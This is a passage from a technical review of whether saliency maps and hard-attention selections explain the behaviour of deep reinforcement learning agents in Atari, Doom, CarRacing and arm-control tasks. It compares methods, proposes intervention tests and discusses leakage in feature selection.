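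The maps correctly marked the score display as important, since changing it affected how the agent played. But the maps' brightness couldn't show how the agent used the score or which changes to it would be harmful.

### The enemies in Amidar

Enemies near the player also seemed to be brighter than distant ones, which suggested that the agent watched for nearby enemies in order to avoid them. Atrey and colleagues first checked this impression over 1,000 frames of ordinary play. They then moved the enemies closer or farther away and measured the brightness again. If closer enemies are brighter, the correlation between distance and brightness should be clearly negative:

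| Enemy | Ordinary play | After moving the enemy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.036 | −0.001 |
| 2 | −0.030 | 0.039 |
| 3 | 0.119 | −0.022 |
| 4 | −0.275 | −0.028 |
| 5 | 0.047 | −0.063 |

(For the second enemy, the paper prints −0.298, but its p-value of 0.35 fits −0.030.)

The impression was largely wrong. Only the fourth enemy was noticeably brighter when it was close, and this relation disappeared when the researchers moved the enemy themselves. The third enemy was slightly brighter when it was far away. The experiment measured brightness and not evasive moves, so the agent could still be avoiding nearby enemies, but the maps provide no evidence that it was.

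Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring what an agent might be doing, but not for explaining it. Their experiments show that a convincing pattern in a map can fail a simple check. They cover only one type of agent and two games, so they can't show how often such readings are wrong.

### Which methods pass automatic tests?

Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, tested the maps without relying on anyone's interpretation. They compared five methods on agents that estimate Q-values in Ms. Pacman, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout:

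| Method | How it changes the image | What it scores |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion Sensitivity | Covers one square at a time | Drop in the chosen action's Q-value |
| Noise Sensitivity | Blurs one circle at a time | Squared change in all outputs, as in Greydanus's method |
| RISE | Covers many random combinations of areas | Average Q-value of the chosen action, weighted by how visible each pixel was |
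| LIME | Blacks out combinations of irregular segments | Weight of each segment in a simple model fitted to the results |
| SARFA | Covers or blurs one area at a time | Drop in the chosen action's probability, discounting effects on the other actions |

The first test, known as a sanity check, replaces the network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting at the output. A map that reflects what the agent learned should then change a great deal. Occlusion Sensitivity, RISE and SARFA passed. LIME's results were mixed because its maps barely changed according to one of the three similarity measures. Huber and colleagues think this measure mainly detected the edges of the segments, which stay in the same places whatever the network has learned.

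Randomising the output layer hardly changed the Noise Sensitivity maps, although that layer has the most direct influence on the action. Covering the circles in black instead of blurring them made little difference, but scoring only the chosen action largely fixed the problem. The squared change in all outputs therefore seems to measure general disturbance in the network more than a change in the agent's decision.

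The second test measures whether the pixels that a map ranks highest affect the output. Huber and colleagues started from either a black image or random pixels, then restored 84 of the original pixels at a time, or about 1.2% of the image, beginning with the highest-ranked. If the ranking is good, the output should recover quickly, so the map's score is the area under the recovery curve.

They also measured two outputs, the Q-value and the advantage. The Q-value includes how good the situation is overall, while the advantage measures only how much better the chosen action is than the average in that situation. The Ms. Pacman results, averaged over 1,000 frames, show how much the outcome depends on these choices. Higher values are better, and LIME's column gives the best of three versions.

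| Output and starting image | Occlusion | Noise | SARFA | RISE | LIME | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-value, black | 3.08 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 1.01 | 2.83 | 0.53 |
| Advantage, black | 1.23 | 0.15 | 1.70 | 0.21 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| Q-value, random pixels | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 1.10 | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| Advantage, random pixels | −0.52 | −0.03 | −0.74 | −0.01 | −0.36 | −0.22 |

No method did well in every test. When the tests started from black, Occlusion Sensitivity was best for the Q-value and SARFA was best for the advantage. When they started from random pixels, both methods did worse than a map of random numbers. When the researchers covered the squares in grey instead of black, Occlusion Sensitivity's third result rose from 0.54 to 2.98, but its results in the tests that started from black fell to about the level of random maps.

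Apparently a map mostly predicts the effects of the kind of change used to make it. Black squares show how the agent reacts to black, which is close to the background color in many Atari games, so covering an object in black resembles deleting it. This makes the black tests more relevant to normal play than the random ones. But the black tests are also somewhat circular, because the map and the test both cover things in black.

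The difference between the two outputs matters for the score display in Amidar. Huber and colleagues found no SARFA map that marked the score, while all the other methods regularly marked it. A high score is a sign that the agent is doing well, so it affects the Q-values of all actions. To learn why the agent turned left, a researcher should use a method that scores the choice between actions. Even then, the display can't be dismissed, because the Amidar agent played differently when its score changed.

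### Following attention through training

In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (first posted November 2025, revised 2026), Charlotte Beylier and colleagues accept most of these objections but argue that maps can still provide evidence if researchers turn them into measurements and compare them under controlled conditions. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues had already measured how much relevance Breakout agents gave to objects as training progressed, in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (2019). Beylier's team extends this approach to more agents and tasks, and adds tests of behaviour.

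Their unit of measurement is the attention profile, which adds up relevance by object. Relevance propagation first determines how much each unit in the last hidden layer contributed to the output. The method keeps the units that account for 90% of the total, and traces each one back to the pixels. The attention given to an object o is

h(o) = average over images of Σₖ Rₖ × Rₖ(o)

where Rₖ is the relevance of unit k, and Rₖ(o) is the part of that unit's relevance that comes from the object's pixels. If two units have relevances of 6 and 4, and a paddle supplies half of the first and a quarter of the second, the paddle gets 3 + 1 = 4 out of 10, or 40%. The researchers average over 50 images and use the same images throughout training, so any change in the profile has to come from the agent.

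A large object can receive more relevance just because it has more pixels. This makes a single agent's profile hard to interpret, but comparing agents on the same images avoids much of the problem. Beylier and colleagues also repeated their main Atari and Pong comparisons with two gradient methods and a perturbation method, and found the same overall patterns.

#### Brick colours in Breakout

The first study compared four training methods. DQN and QR-DQN learn Q-values from a large store of past experiences, while A2C and PPO adjust the policy more directly and use recent experience. In Breakout, all the agents' attention soon shifted away from the bricks and score display and toward the ball and paddle, before their scores improved much. Later, the DQN and QR-DQN agents' attention shifted back toward the bricks, which ended up with about 60% of it, compared with about 20% for A2C and PPO.

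The researchers then changed the colour of the bricks and measured the relative change in score:

Δr = (score after the change − normal score) / normal score

During training, the result approached −1 for DQN and QR-DQN, meaning they lost almost all of their points, while it stayed near zero for A2C and PPO. As a control, the researchers changed a similar number of pixels in the score display and the wall above the bricks, and none of the agents did noticeably worse. QR-DQN's normal score was about the same as those of A2C and PPO, around 400, so this weakness would not have been visible from the scores alone.

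This is much stronger evidence than a heatmap alone, because the profiles matched the result of an experiment that could have turned out otherwise. But the two groups of agents also differ in how they learn, and this or another difference could have made DQN and QR-DQN both attend to the bricks and be sensitive to their colour. A stricter test would compare agents trained by the same method and check whether those that attend more to the bricks lose more points.

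#### Two balls in Pong

The second study used A2C for all agents and changed only the reward. In the basic game, agents earned points as in normal Pong. A second version added another ball that had no effect on the reward, and a third rewarded the agent whenever its paddle hit that second ball. Agents in the last two versions saw the same kind of picture, so differences between their profiles should come from the reward.

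With 50 agents per version, the profiles separated almost perfectly, scoring 0.97 on a scale from 0 (no separation) to 1 (complete separation). Agents paid most attention to the first ball when the second was worthless, and to the second when hitting it earned a reward. They still paid some attention to the worthless ball.

To test whether these profiles matched behaviour, the researchers gave 20 agents per version 100 trials each in which they could reach only one of the two balls. The agents most often went for the ball that had received more attention, and swapping the balls' colours did not change this. Agents trained with the worthless ball sometimes went for it too, which suggests that the attention remaining on that ball was not just an artefact of the maps.

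The comparison supports a link between attention and preference across the two reward schemes, but it doesn't show that attention caused the preference, since the reward shaped both. A developer could still use such a profile as an early warning that an agent has learned a preference for something worthless.

#### Buttons that move

The third study used a simulated human arm with 26 muscles and 5 joints. The agent received a camera image and proprioception, which is information about the arm's own position and movement. In one task it had to press one of four coloured buttons, depending on the colour of a display. PPO agents gave more attention to proprioception than to vision. Because the buttons never moved, an agent could learn where each one was and then only needed to look at the display.

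Beylier and colleagues tested this idea by training new agents with buttons that shifted randomly by 10 centimetres. These agents paid significantly more attention to the buttons (p = 0.009). However, they also performed far worse, with an average score of −4.5 ± 12.0 compared with 76.4 ± 0.25 for agents with fixed buttons. (The text mentions three agents per task, but the statistics fit ten in each group.)

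The researchers take this as evidence that the original agents had overfitted to a redundant cue. That is plausible, but the comparison is less clear because the new agents, unlike the original ones, had hardly learned the task. Their extra attention may partly reflect incomplete learning. A more direct test would be to move the buttons for the original agents and check whether their hands still went to the old places.

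Attention profiles also depend on a list of objects chosen in advance. Beylier and colleagues point out that distances and speeds are hard to include in such a list. An agent that avoids a ghost depends on the distance between the ghost and the player, and a profile would split this single fact between two objects.

### What a map alone can establish

A bright area in a blur map shows that blurring that part of this frame changes the network's output, since the map is made by testing each part in turn. It doesn't show that the agent has recognised the object there, or that it would respond the same way if the object were somewhere else. Gradient maps show only how the output reacts to tiny changes in the input, and relevance maps show how one particular rule divides the output among the pixels.

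Dark areas are even harder to interpret, because an agent can have two sources for the same information. Suppose a driving agent brakes if it detects either a red traffic light or the brake lights of the car in front. When both are lit, the agent still brakes if either one alone is blurred. Both therefore look dark on the map, although the agent would drive on if both disappeared. RISE and LIME can detect some of these cases because they cover several areas at once, but no method can try every combination.

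Maps are therefore most reliable for showing whether the network reacts to a certain place. The dots at the top of the screen are a good example, because no sensible strategy would depend on them. Maps can also suggest where to look for a problem. Greydanus and colleagues noticed that their weak Ms. Pacman agents didn't seem to track the ghosts, so they checked the rewards and found that the agents lost no reward when a ghost caught them.

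Testing a claim about strategy requires changing the game in a way that would affect the agent's behaviour if the claim were true. For the Breakout tunnel, this would mean moving the tunnel and recording where the agent sends the ball.

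## Do the selected regions explain what the agent does?

Hard selection shows exactly which regions an agent chose, but whether those regions explain its actions depends on what the controller does with them. Researchers disagree about the best-known example, AttentionAgent playing DoomTakeCover. Pictures of the agent playing show marks on the fireballs, which suggests that it dodges them, but an agent from 2025 gets a similar score without marking any fireballs.

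### One region instead of ten patches

Pinto and Tavares replaced the square patches with proto-objects, which are connected areas of similar appearance, such as a stretch of grass or a monster. To find them, their agent mixes each pixel's red, green and blue values into three new values using a few evolved weights. It then rounds each new value to one bit, which leaves at most eight colours, and groups neighbouring pixels of the same colour into regions.

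Eleven numbers describe each region: three for its colour, two for its centre of mass, and six for its area, the width, height and area of its bounding box, the box's proportions, and how much of the box it fills. The agent scores the regions against each other much as AttentionAgent scores its patches, but it keeps only the highest-scoring region and passes that region's centre of mass to the controller. The controller therefore receives two numbers per frame instead of 20.

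A frame contains about 13 regions in CarRacing and 11 in DoomTakeCover, compared with 529 patches. The ranking needs only 63 parameters instead of 1,184, and the whole agent has 1,406 instead of 3,667. Pinto and Tavares compared it with a patch agent that they retrained on the same reduced budget. The scores are averages over 400 test episodes, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Agent | Parameters | CarRacing | DoomTakeCover |
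|---|---|---|---|
| Ten patches | 3,667 | 889 ± 6 | 959 ± 59 |
| One region | 1,406 | 910 ± 1 | 931 ± 57 |
| Ten regions, larger model | 2,671 | no score | 1,193 ± 75 |

The one-region agent is clearly better in CarRacing, although the original AttentionAgent scored 914 with eight times as many training episodes. In DoomTakeCover, the difference between one region and ten patches could easily be chance. The larger model did much better, but it also had longer keys and queries and wider filters, so the extra regions may not be the only reason. If the larger model also divides the frame into about 11 regions, keeping ten of them leaves out almost nothing, and a viewer would learn very little from seeing them marked.

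In CarRacing, the one-region agent marks the smaller area of grass, which is usually on the side the car must turn towards. AttentionAgent mostly marks the borders of the road. Both choices make sense to a person, so sensible-looking marks don't show which of several workable strategies an agent has learned.

### The dispute about the fireballs

In DoomTakeCover, the one-region agent watches the rightmost monster and moves left and right in a steady rhythm. In the frame that Pinto and Tavares show, it can't mark the fireballs because colour rounding has merged them with their surroundings. The constant movement works because monsters aim at the player's current position, which the player has usually left by the time the fireball arrives.

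Pinto and Tavares infer from the similar scores that the patch agent's LSTM "might also be relying primarily on periodic movement and ignoring projectile coordinates". This is a conjecture, since they did not change the fireball positions that the patch agent's controller receives and check whether the agent moved differently.

The conjecture is plausible, because an LSTM can produce a rhythm even if its input never changes, and evolution can select any strategy that keeps the agent alive. A score of 931 is also well above the 750 needed to solve the game. But similar scores are weak evidence of similar strategies. The confidence intervals are wide enough that the patch agent could be better by about 110 points or worse by about 50. The original AttentionAgent, which produced the published pictures, averaged 1,125 over 100 episodes, almost three standard errors above the one-region agent's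 score, so it may have been doing more than moving in rhythm.

The patch agent also can't select the rightmost monster in the same way, because its ranking has no information about where a patch is, whereas the one-region agent's ranking receives each region's centre of mass. The patch agent's controller could still ignore its input and move in rhythm, but it would have had to learn that strategy differently.

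Pinto and Tavares add that their ten-region agent "seems more reactive to fireballs". This fits its higher score, but they judged its reactions by eye. Their account of the one-region agent is not entirely consistent. They suggest that its controller has to learn to disregard walls, which the ranking selects when there are no fireballs on screen. But if the rounding always removes the fireballs, the ranking can't depend on whether there are any.

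### A similar case in Pong

Researchers have intervened in Pong and found that agents depended on something other than the ball. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) built agents that list the objects on the screen, calculate relations between them, such as distances, and then choose an action with a decision tree. A person can trace how the tree chose any action. In Pong, the tree compared the height of the agent's paddle with the height of the enemy's and largely ignored the ball.

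In Pong, the enemy's paddle follows the ball with a small delay, so their heights are over 99% correlated. To test whether ordinary convolutional agents also relied on the enemy, Delfosse and colleagues made it invisible while it kept playing. Both kinds of agent fell to the level of random play. The convolutional agents' importance maps had marked the player, the ball and the enemy, which looked like a sensible basis for playing the game.

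Delfosse and colleagues conclude that these maps may not be faithful. The maps correctly marked the enemy as important, but they couldn't show that the agent would fail without it. Hiding the enemy also creates images that the agents had never seen, which could have disrupted them in other ways. But when the researchers trained new agents with the enemy removed from the object list, those agents could play with the enemy visible or hidden, so the enemy's position was an unnecessary shortcut.

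The finding may also explain an observation in *Attention or memory?* (Bramlage and Cortese, 2020). Their Pong agent received coordinates instead of images, and one of its attention maps combined the ball's horizontal position with the enemy's vertical position. They called this curious because the map didn't include the ball's exact position, and suggested that it might indicate a promising direction to shoot. But if the enemy's height is almost the same as the ball's, the two coordinates together approximate the ball's position quite well.

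### Selected regions may go unused

AttentionAgent always selects ten patches, even if its controller uses only a few of them. Evolutionary training doesn't penalize unused patches, so some of the marked patches could be there only to bring the total to ten.

The marks on Doom's status panel may be an example. Tang and colleagues suspected that the controller used them as anchors for estimating its distance from the fireballs. But a panel patch that always appears in the same place on the list gives the controller the same two numbers in every frame. Multiplying them by fixed weights produces a constant, and every LSTM unit already has one. The fireballs' coordinates are already relative to the player's view. A fixed anchor would therefore add no information, although evolution might still have produced a controller that uses it.

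The panel could be more useful to the controller if its place on the list changes. Suppose two fire patches usually rank above eight panel patches. When a third fire patch appears, the last panel patch drops out and the others move down one place. The controller could use this shift to detect more fire on the screen without using the fireballs' exact positions. To test this, researchers would have to change the panel coordinates and the fireball coordinates separately.

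A region can also be bright because the agent uses it for something other than choosing an action. Mott and colleagues applied the blur method to their soft-attention agent in Ms. Pacman. Blurring changed the policy most in areas that matched one attention map, around the player. It changed the estimate of future reward most in areas that matched another map, along the paths ahead. The agent uses this estimate during training but not to choose actions. The second map therefore had more to do with predicting the score, though a viewer might think it showed the agent planning its next move along those paths.

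### Positions without contents

The controller receives only positions, so replacing a marked fireball with a barrel would not change the next action if the ranking still selected the same ten places in the same order. Explaining the action as "The agent saw a fireball on the left and moved right" may therefore credit the controller with information it does not have.

The contents of the marked patches can be misleading. In a CarRacing experiment, Tang and colleagues replaced the background with random noise and trained an agent from scratch. It marked only noise, never the road, but still averaged 577 points. Tang and Ha think it estimated where the lane was from the number of marked patches on either side. If so, the marks were useful because they left a gap where the road was, but a viewer who looked only at the marked patches would think the agent was ignoring the road.

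The action also depends on earlier frames. AttentionAgent's LSTM carries 32 numbers from one frame to the next (16 outputs and 16 stored values), more than the 20 it receives. The one-region agent also carries 32 but receives only two. Pinto and Tavares argue that a single region is enough because the LSTM can combine what it receives over time. The same mark can therefore lead to different actions, and someone who sees only the current frame can't tell which one the agent will take.

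Bramlage and Cortese tested what a trained agent used from its memory. Their agent moved through a small T-shaped maze where the reward alternated between two places, so the location of the last reward indicated where to go next. It could see only the cells within two steps, but had access to its last 32 observations. Soft attention weighted these observations, and all four attention maps highlighted the most recent sighting of a reward. Two also highlighted moments when the agent passed through the central corridor.

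The agent seems to remember where the last reward was and go to the other side, but it relies on other observations too. When the researchers kept the observations that contained a reward and replaced all the others with random ones, the trained agent could no longer solve the task at all. The memory of the reward was also necessary, because the agent chose left or right at random once the reward was more than 32 steps in the past.

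This experiment changed what the agent had stored and measured what it did, which is the kind of evidence missing for AttentionAgent. But random memories also form sequences that cannot occur in the maze, so they may have confused the agent as well as removing information. Agents trained with random memories from the start still learned to perform well, given enough time. Bramlage and Cortese suggest that these agents relied on the time between rewards. Since agents can learn the task in different ways, the experiment shows what that particular agent depended on but not what the task requires.

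### Discarded patches still vote

In the earlier three-patch example, the agent never selected patch 1, but changing that patch's votes moved the mark from patch 2 to patch 3. The example assumes that the other patches vote as before, which can happen in the real agent. A patch's key determines how it votes, and its query determines how many votes it attracts. Each is only four numbers calculated from 147 pixel values, so the pixels can usually change in many ways that affect the key but not the query.

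Pinto and Tavares report that, at one stage of evolution, their CarRacing agent learned to separate the red markings at the corners from the rest of the track. They suggest that these regions could help by voting for the adjacent grass, so that the agent selects the correct side. If so, the picture would mark only the grass, even though the red markings determined which grass was selected.

*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) proved that selection methods can leave out features that determine which other features are useful, even when training works perfectly. Its example is a patient with chest pain. A blood test for troponin, which rises after heart injury, determines whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray is more useful for predicting survival. The selector can mark the scan for some patients and the X-ray for others, without ever marking the blood test.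 The predictor doesn't need the troponin result because it can infer it from which test the selector marked.

They also showed that the selector can make the entire decision. A network that could pass on only one pixel of a handwritten digit achieved 96% accuracy. One pixel's brightness can't identify a digit, so the selector must have classified the digit and encoded the answer in its choice of pixel. Training a new predictor on the selected pixels doesn't reveal the problem, because it can learn the code too. The same weakness affects the comparison by Shi and colleagues, who trained new policies on the pixels that different methods had marked.

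Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, call this kind of hidden information "leakage". In their simple example, two features can each be 0 or 1, and the task is to predict their sum. The selector shows the first feature if both are 1, the second if only one of them is 1, and nothing if both are 0. A predictor that has learned this rule gets every sum right, although it never receives more than one feature.

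They prove that a selector has no leakage if and only if the probability of each selection depends only on the values of the selected features. The three-patch example violates this condition because patch 2 looks the same in both cases, but the agent selects it in only one. Almost any ranking violates it too, because selecting the top ten reveals that the other 519 patches ranked lower. This leakage can be harmless. For example, if all ten marks are on walls, the controller may correctly infer that there is no fire on the screen.

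Oosterhuis and colleagues propose a method that avoids leakage by selecting features one step at a time. The selector makes its first choice without seeing any features. It can base each later choice only on the features it has already revealed, and it cannot remove any of them. An image agent could do something similar by looking at one patch and using its contents to decide where to look next. It might miss a fireball that AttentionAgent would find immediately, but the patches it had already seen would fully explain each decision about where to look next.

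Recent image classifiers have the same gap. *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (2025) calls its attention maps inherently faithful because the second stage can't use anything outside the selected area. But the first stage processes the whole image to choose that area. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) reports that researchers have observed leakage in several kinds of model but have not measured how much the accuracy of part-based classifiers depends on it.

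### The best case for reading the patches

AttentionAgent's controller gets all its information about the current frame from 20 numbers. This rules out many explanations of the agent's behavior that would be possible for an ordinary network, though Tang and Ha's claim that the agent makes its decisions "solely on these patches" is too strong.

In CarRacing, there is a fairly strong argument that the controller uses at least some of the selected positions. The track is different in every episode, so the agent can't drive well from memory or by repeating a fixed movement, and the selected positions are its only source of information about the road ahead. The argument doesn't show which positions the controller uses or how. It is much weaker in DoomTakeCover, where the agent may do well just by moving in rhythm.

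AttentionAgent's ranking is also poorly suited to making the decision itself, unlike the selector in the digit experiment. It uses neither positions nor earlier frames, so although it can rank regions showing fire highly, it can't detect that a fireball is on the left and encode "move right" in its selection. The one-region agent lacks this safeguard because its ranking receives positions.

A single discarded patch also has limited influence. Each patch has only one vote to distribute, so redistributing it can change the gap between two other patches by at most two votes. If the tenth patch leads the eleventh by more than that, the selection stays the same. However, a new background changes hundreds of votes at once.

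The high rank of patches with fire also supports this reading, but evolution may not be the only cause. Keys and queries depend on pixel values, so a bright patch may get an unusually high or low score even before training. Comparing the evolved ranking with rankings from several sets of random weights would show how much of the preference for fire is learned.

### Tests that would settle the dispute

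Researchers could test the fireball explanation by changing the coordinates after the selection and before the controller receives them, which would leave the game and the ranking unchanged. They would run the controller twice from the same saved LSTM state, once with the real coordinates and once with the altered ones, and compare the actions. They could then play whole episodes with altered coordinates to see whether the agent survives as long as before.

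Changing one coordinate might not be enough. Neighbouring patches overlap, so several marks may be on the same fireball, and the controller could still locate it from the others. The test should therefore move all the marks on a fireball together. The new positions should also come from real frames where possible, because the controller might react strangely to combinations it has never received. The two explanations predict different results:

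| Change | If the agent dodges fireballs | If it moves in rhythm |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the fireballs' coordinates | It dies sooner | It survives about as long |
| Move a fireball's marks to the other side | It often changes direction | It moves as before |
| Replay the coordinates from another episode | It dies sooner | It survives about as long |
| Make monsters aim where the player is heading | It still avoids many fireballs | It gets hit more often |

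The agent could also do both, for example by moving in rhythm until a fireball comes close. The changes would then affect its actions only at certain moments, so researchers should compare individual actions as well as average survival times.

In CarRacing, they could shift all ten positions slightly to the right. A controller that steers by the road's edges should then steer further right. Shifting one position at a time would show which marks matter most, although overlapping marks could again hide an effect.

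To measure the influence of discarded patches, researchers could change an unmarked part of the image and test the agent twice, once letting it select its patches again and once forcing it to keep the original ten. If the action changes only when the agent selects again, the unmarked part affected the action through the vote.

Neither Tang and colleagues nor Pinto and Tavares report any of these tests. Experiments by Mott, Delfosse, and Bramlage and Cortese show that such interventions are practical, but used agents with different designs. Tang and colleagues have published their code, and AttentionAgent's controller has fewer than 2,500 parameters, so testing it would take little computing power.

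## Do the readings hold when irrelevant parts of the picture change?

A change to an unimportant part of the picture should not affect AttentionAgent's controller as long as the ranking still selects the same ten patches. Tang and colleagues tested trained agents on altered versions of both games for 100 episodes per version, without further training. Small changes hardly lowered AttentionAgent's scores, but a new background could stop it from driving at all.

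### Small changes to both games

Tang and colleagues changed the picture in ways that kept the task the same and hid nothing important. In CarRacing, they shifted the colours of the road and the grass by separate random amounts in each episode, covered the left and right edges of the screen with black bars, or placed a red blob ahead and to the right of the car, where it hid little of the road. In DoomTakeCover, they raised the walls, changed the texture of the floor, or added a blue sign with text near the top of the screen.

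They also reran the comparison agents, so those agents' scores in the original games differ somewhat from the published ones. The tables give averages and standard deviations.

| CarRacing | Original | Colours | Side bars | Red blob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttentionAgent | 914 ± 15 | 866 ± 112 | 900 ± 35 | 898 ± 53 |
| World model | 901 ± 37 | 655 ± 353 | 166 ± 137 | 446 ± 299 |
| Genetic algorithm | 859 ± 79 | 442 ± 362 | 675 ± 254 | 833 ± 135 |
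| PPO | 865 ± 159 | 505 ± 464 | 615 ± 217 | 855 ± 172 |

| DoomTakeCover | Original | Higher walls | New floor | Hovering text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttentionAgent | 1125 ± 589 | 934 ± 560 | 1120 ± 613 | 1035 ± 627 |
| World model | 959 ± 564 | 243 ± 104 | 218 ± 69 | 240 ± 63 |

In CarRacing, AttentionAgent lost about 5% of its score when the colours changed and less than 2% with the bars or the blob. The new colours also raised the standard deviation of its scores from 15 to 112, so the agent must have driven much worse in some episodes.

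Tang and colleagues write that their agent generalises well while the baselines fail. The world model did fail. Its controller receives a compressed version of the whole image, which they suggest keeps whatever helps to redraw the picture, whether or not it matters for driving. But the red blob hardly affected PPO or the genetic algorithm, and the small differences in their scores could be chance.

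Each side bar is about seven pixels wide in the agent's 96-pixel image, so the two bars touch roughly 92 of the 529 patches. The vote can tolerate that much change, since the agent still drove almost as well as before with about a sixth of the votes coming from altered patches.

In DoomTakeCover, the drop with higher walls is a little over twice its standard error and probably real, while the other two drops could be chance. All three scores are well above the 750 that counts as solved. However, they don't show whether the agent dodges fireballs or just moves in rhythm, because a rhythm that ignores the picture would also work with a new floor or a floating sign.

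Tang and colleagues say that their changes are "catered to attention-based methods". They did not change the objects that matter, and they expect that their agent might do as badly as other methods or worse if those objects changed. For example, if the fireballs changed colour, the patches containing them could drop out of the top ten, and the controller would no longer receive their positions.

### When the marks show the mistake

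Tang and colleagues also added a second lane next to the real one in CarRacing, with a different amount of blue in its colour. The marks moved to the fake lane, and the car crossed over to drive there. They conclude that much of the agent's ability to cope with changes comes from attending to the right thing rather than from reasoning about the task.

When a video of a cat replaced the grass, the marks moved to the cat and the car stopped. A video of the arcade game *The King of Fighters* also drew the marks away from the road.

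The policy is wrong in each of these cases, but the reading is still useful. The controller receives only ten positions from the current frame, so the cat can only have stopped the car by affecting those positions. A developer who sees the marks on the cat knows that the selection has failed and that checking only the steering would miss the problem.

The marks do not show why the selection failed. A patch of the cat may rank highly because of its own pixels, or because patches from the rest of the video raise its score. To find out, the researchers could paste the cat onto the normal green background, which would leave most of the patches that contribute to the score unchanged.

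### Steering by the gaps

The trained agent also failed when random noise replaced the grass, scoring −58 ± 12. An episode of 1,000 frames subtracts 100 points from the score, so a car that uses all the frames and ends at −58 has visited only about 4% of the track.

The agents that Tang and colleagues trained on noise from scratch did better, although, as mentioned earlier, they marked only noise and never the road. The researchers tried a smaller K, since having fewer patches might force the agent to concentrate on the road. It didn't, and the scores fell:

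| Patches kept (K) | Score on the noise background |
|---|---|
| 5 | 452 ± 210 |
| 10 | 577 ± 243 |
| 20 | 660 ± 259 |

Tang and Ha suggest that the agent locates the lane from the number of marks on each side, which would also explain why more patches help. Suppose the road divides the noise into two equal halves and the marks fall on the noise at random. On average, half the marks are on the left, but in a single frame that share typically varies by 22 percentage points with five marks, 16 with ten and 11 with twenty. More marks therefore give the controller a better estimate of the road's position. This model is rough, because the ranking is not random and the LSTM can combine several frames.

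The marks mislead a viewer who takes them for the objects that matter, and they also can't show whether the policy works. They are off the road with both the cat video and the noise, but the car stops with the video and gets around the track with the noise. A developer who judged the agents by their marks alone would reject both. One way to tell the agents apart would be to paint noise over part of the road. If the agent steers by the gap, some marks should appear in it, and the car should change direction even though the road's course is the same.

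### A second attention layer

*The Sensory Neuron as a Transformer* (Tang and Ha, 2021) addresses the problem with backgrounds. It adds an attention layer, AttentionNeuron, in front of AttentionAgent's ranking. This layer is permutation-invariant, so shuffling the pieces of the image doesn't change its output. In CarRacing, the agent averaged 801 without reshuffling and 732 with the pieces reshuffled every 25 frames.

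The agent first converts the last four frames to grey and cuts them into 256 patches of 6 by 6 pixels, which do not overlap. It calculates a key and a value for each patch. The key depends on how the patch changed from frame to frame and on the agent's previous action. The value depends on the patch's grey levels. There are also 1,024 queries, which are the same for every image. If Q, K and V are the tables of queries, keys and values, the layer computes

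m = softmax(QKᵀ / √16) V

Each row of the result is a weighted average of the values of all the patches. For example, if three patches have the values 5, 1 and 3 and a query's weights for them are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the average is 3.5 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 4. Shuffling the patches moves the weights along with the values, so the average is still 4.

The agent arranges the result's 1,024 rows of 16 numbers in a 32-by-32 grid. It then applies AttentionAgent's ranking, treating each cell as a patch, selects ten, and passes their grid positions to the LSTM.

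The researchers trained this agent on the normal green background and tested it on four pictures it had never seen. They compared it with NetRand, a method that passes the training images through a layer with random weights so that the agent can't rely on particular colours or textures. They also trained a combination of NetRand and AttentionAgent.

| Agent | Green background | King of Fighters | Mount Fuji | Ukiyo-e print | "DS" |
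|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttentionAgent | 901 ± 54 | −81 ± 4 | −57 ± 38 | −107 ± 50 | −56 ± 23 |
| NetRand | 480 ± 144 | 20 ± 84 | 356 ± 159 | 533 ± 111 | −27 ± 34 |
| NetRand with AttentionAgent | 885 ± 64 | −51 ± 14 | 709 ± 94 | 656 ± 131 | 122 ± 134 |
| AttentionNeuron with AttentionAgent | 801 ± 147 | 646 ± 189 | 503 ± 152 | 661 ± 140 | 171 ± 146 |

The new layer helps. AttentionAgent could not drive on any of the four backgrounds, while the new agent drove fairly well on three. The researchers describe the new agent's losses as mostly mild, but they range from 17% on the ukiyo-e print to 79% on the background labelled "DS". The new agent also scores 100 points lower on the normal track, which the researchers attribute to the time it needs to identify its shuffled inputs.

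It is less clear that permutation invariance is responsible. NetRand with AttentionAgent has no permutation-invariant layer, yet it does better than the new agent on Mount Fuji and about equally well on the ukiyo-e print. The new agent's big advantage is on the *King of Fighters* background. It also differs from AttentionAgent in other ways that could help with new backgrounds: its input has no colour, it normalises each patch, and its keys depend on movement. If a background picture stayed still while the road moved, the frame differences alone could separate the two. The researchers suspect that the layer has learned to remove irrelevant information, but they compared only complete agents, so the scores don't show which of these features mattered.

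### What the new marks show

The original reading doesn't work for AttentionNeuron, because the ten selected cells no longer correspond to fixed places in the image. A cell might draw mainly on the left border of the road in one frame and on the right border in the next. The researchers therefore mark the patch with the largest share in each row, which leaves only 10 to 20 distinct patches per frame. In the examples they show, these patches lie along the borders of the road on both the green background and an unseen background.

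This guarantees much less than the original reading, although the two look alike. The largest of 256 shares may be small, so the unmarked patches can contribute most of a row's content. The marks also come from all 1,024 rows, although the controller receives only the positions of ten. Some marked patches may therefore affect only rows that the agent discards. Tracing just the ten selected rows back to the image would show more accurately what the controller depends on.

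Earlier frames also affect the ranking. At first, the car kept swerving on straight stretches. The researchers suspect that swerving made consecutive frames differ more and so gave the keys more information. They stopped the swerving by blending the layer's output with its previous output, so the grid used for the ranking now contains traces of earlier frames that the marks do not show.

The marks suggest that the agent finds the road again on a new background, and the scores fit this. Marks from the "DS" background, where the agent mostly failed, would be a more useful check. If they were still on the road's borders, the failure would have to come from how the rest of the agent uses those patches.

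### Training with a changing background

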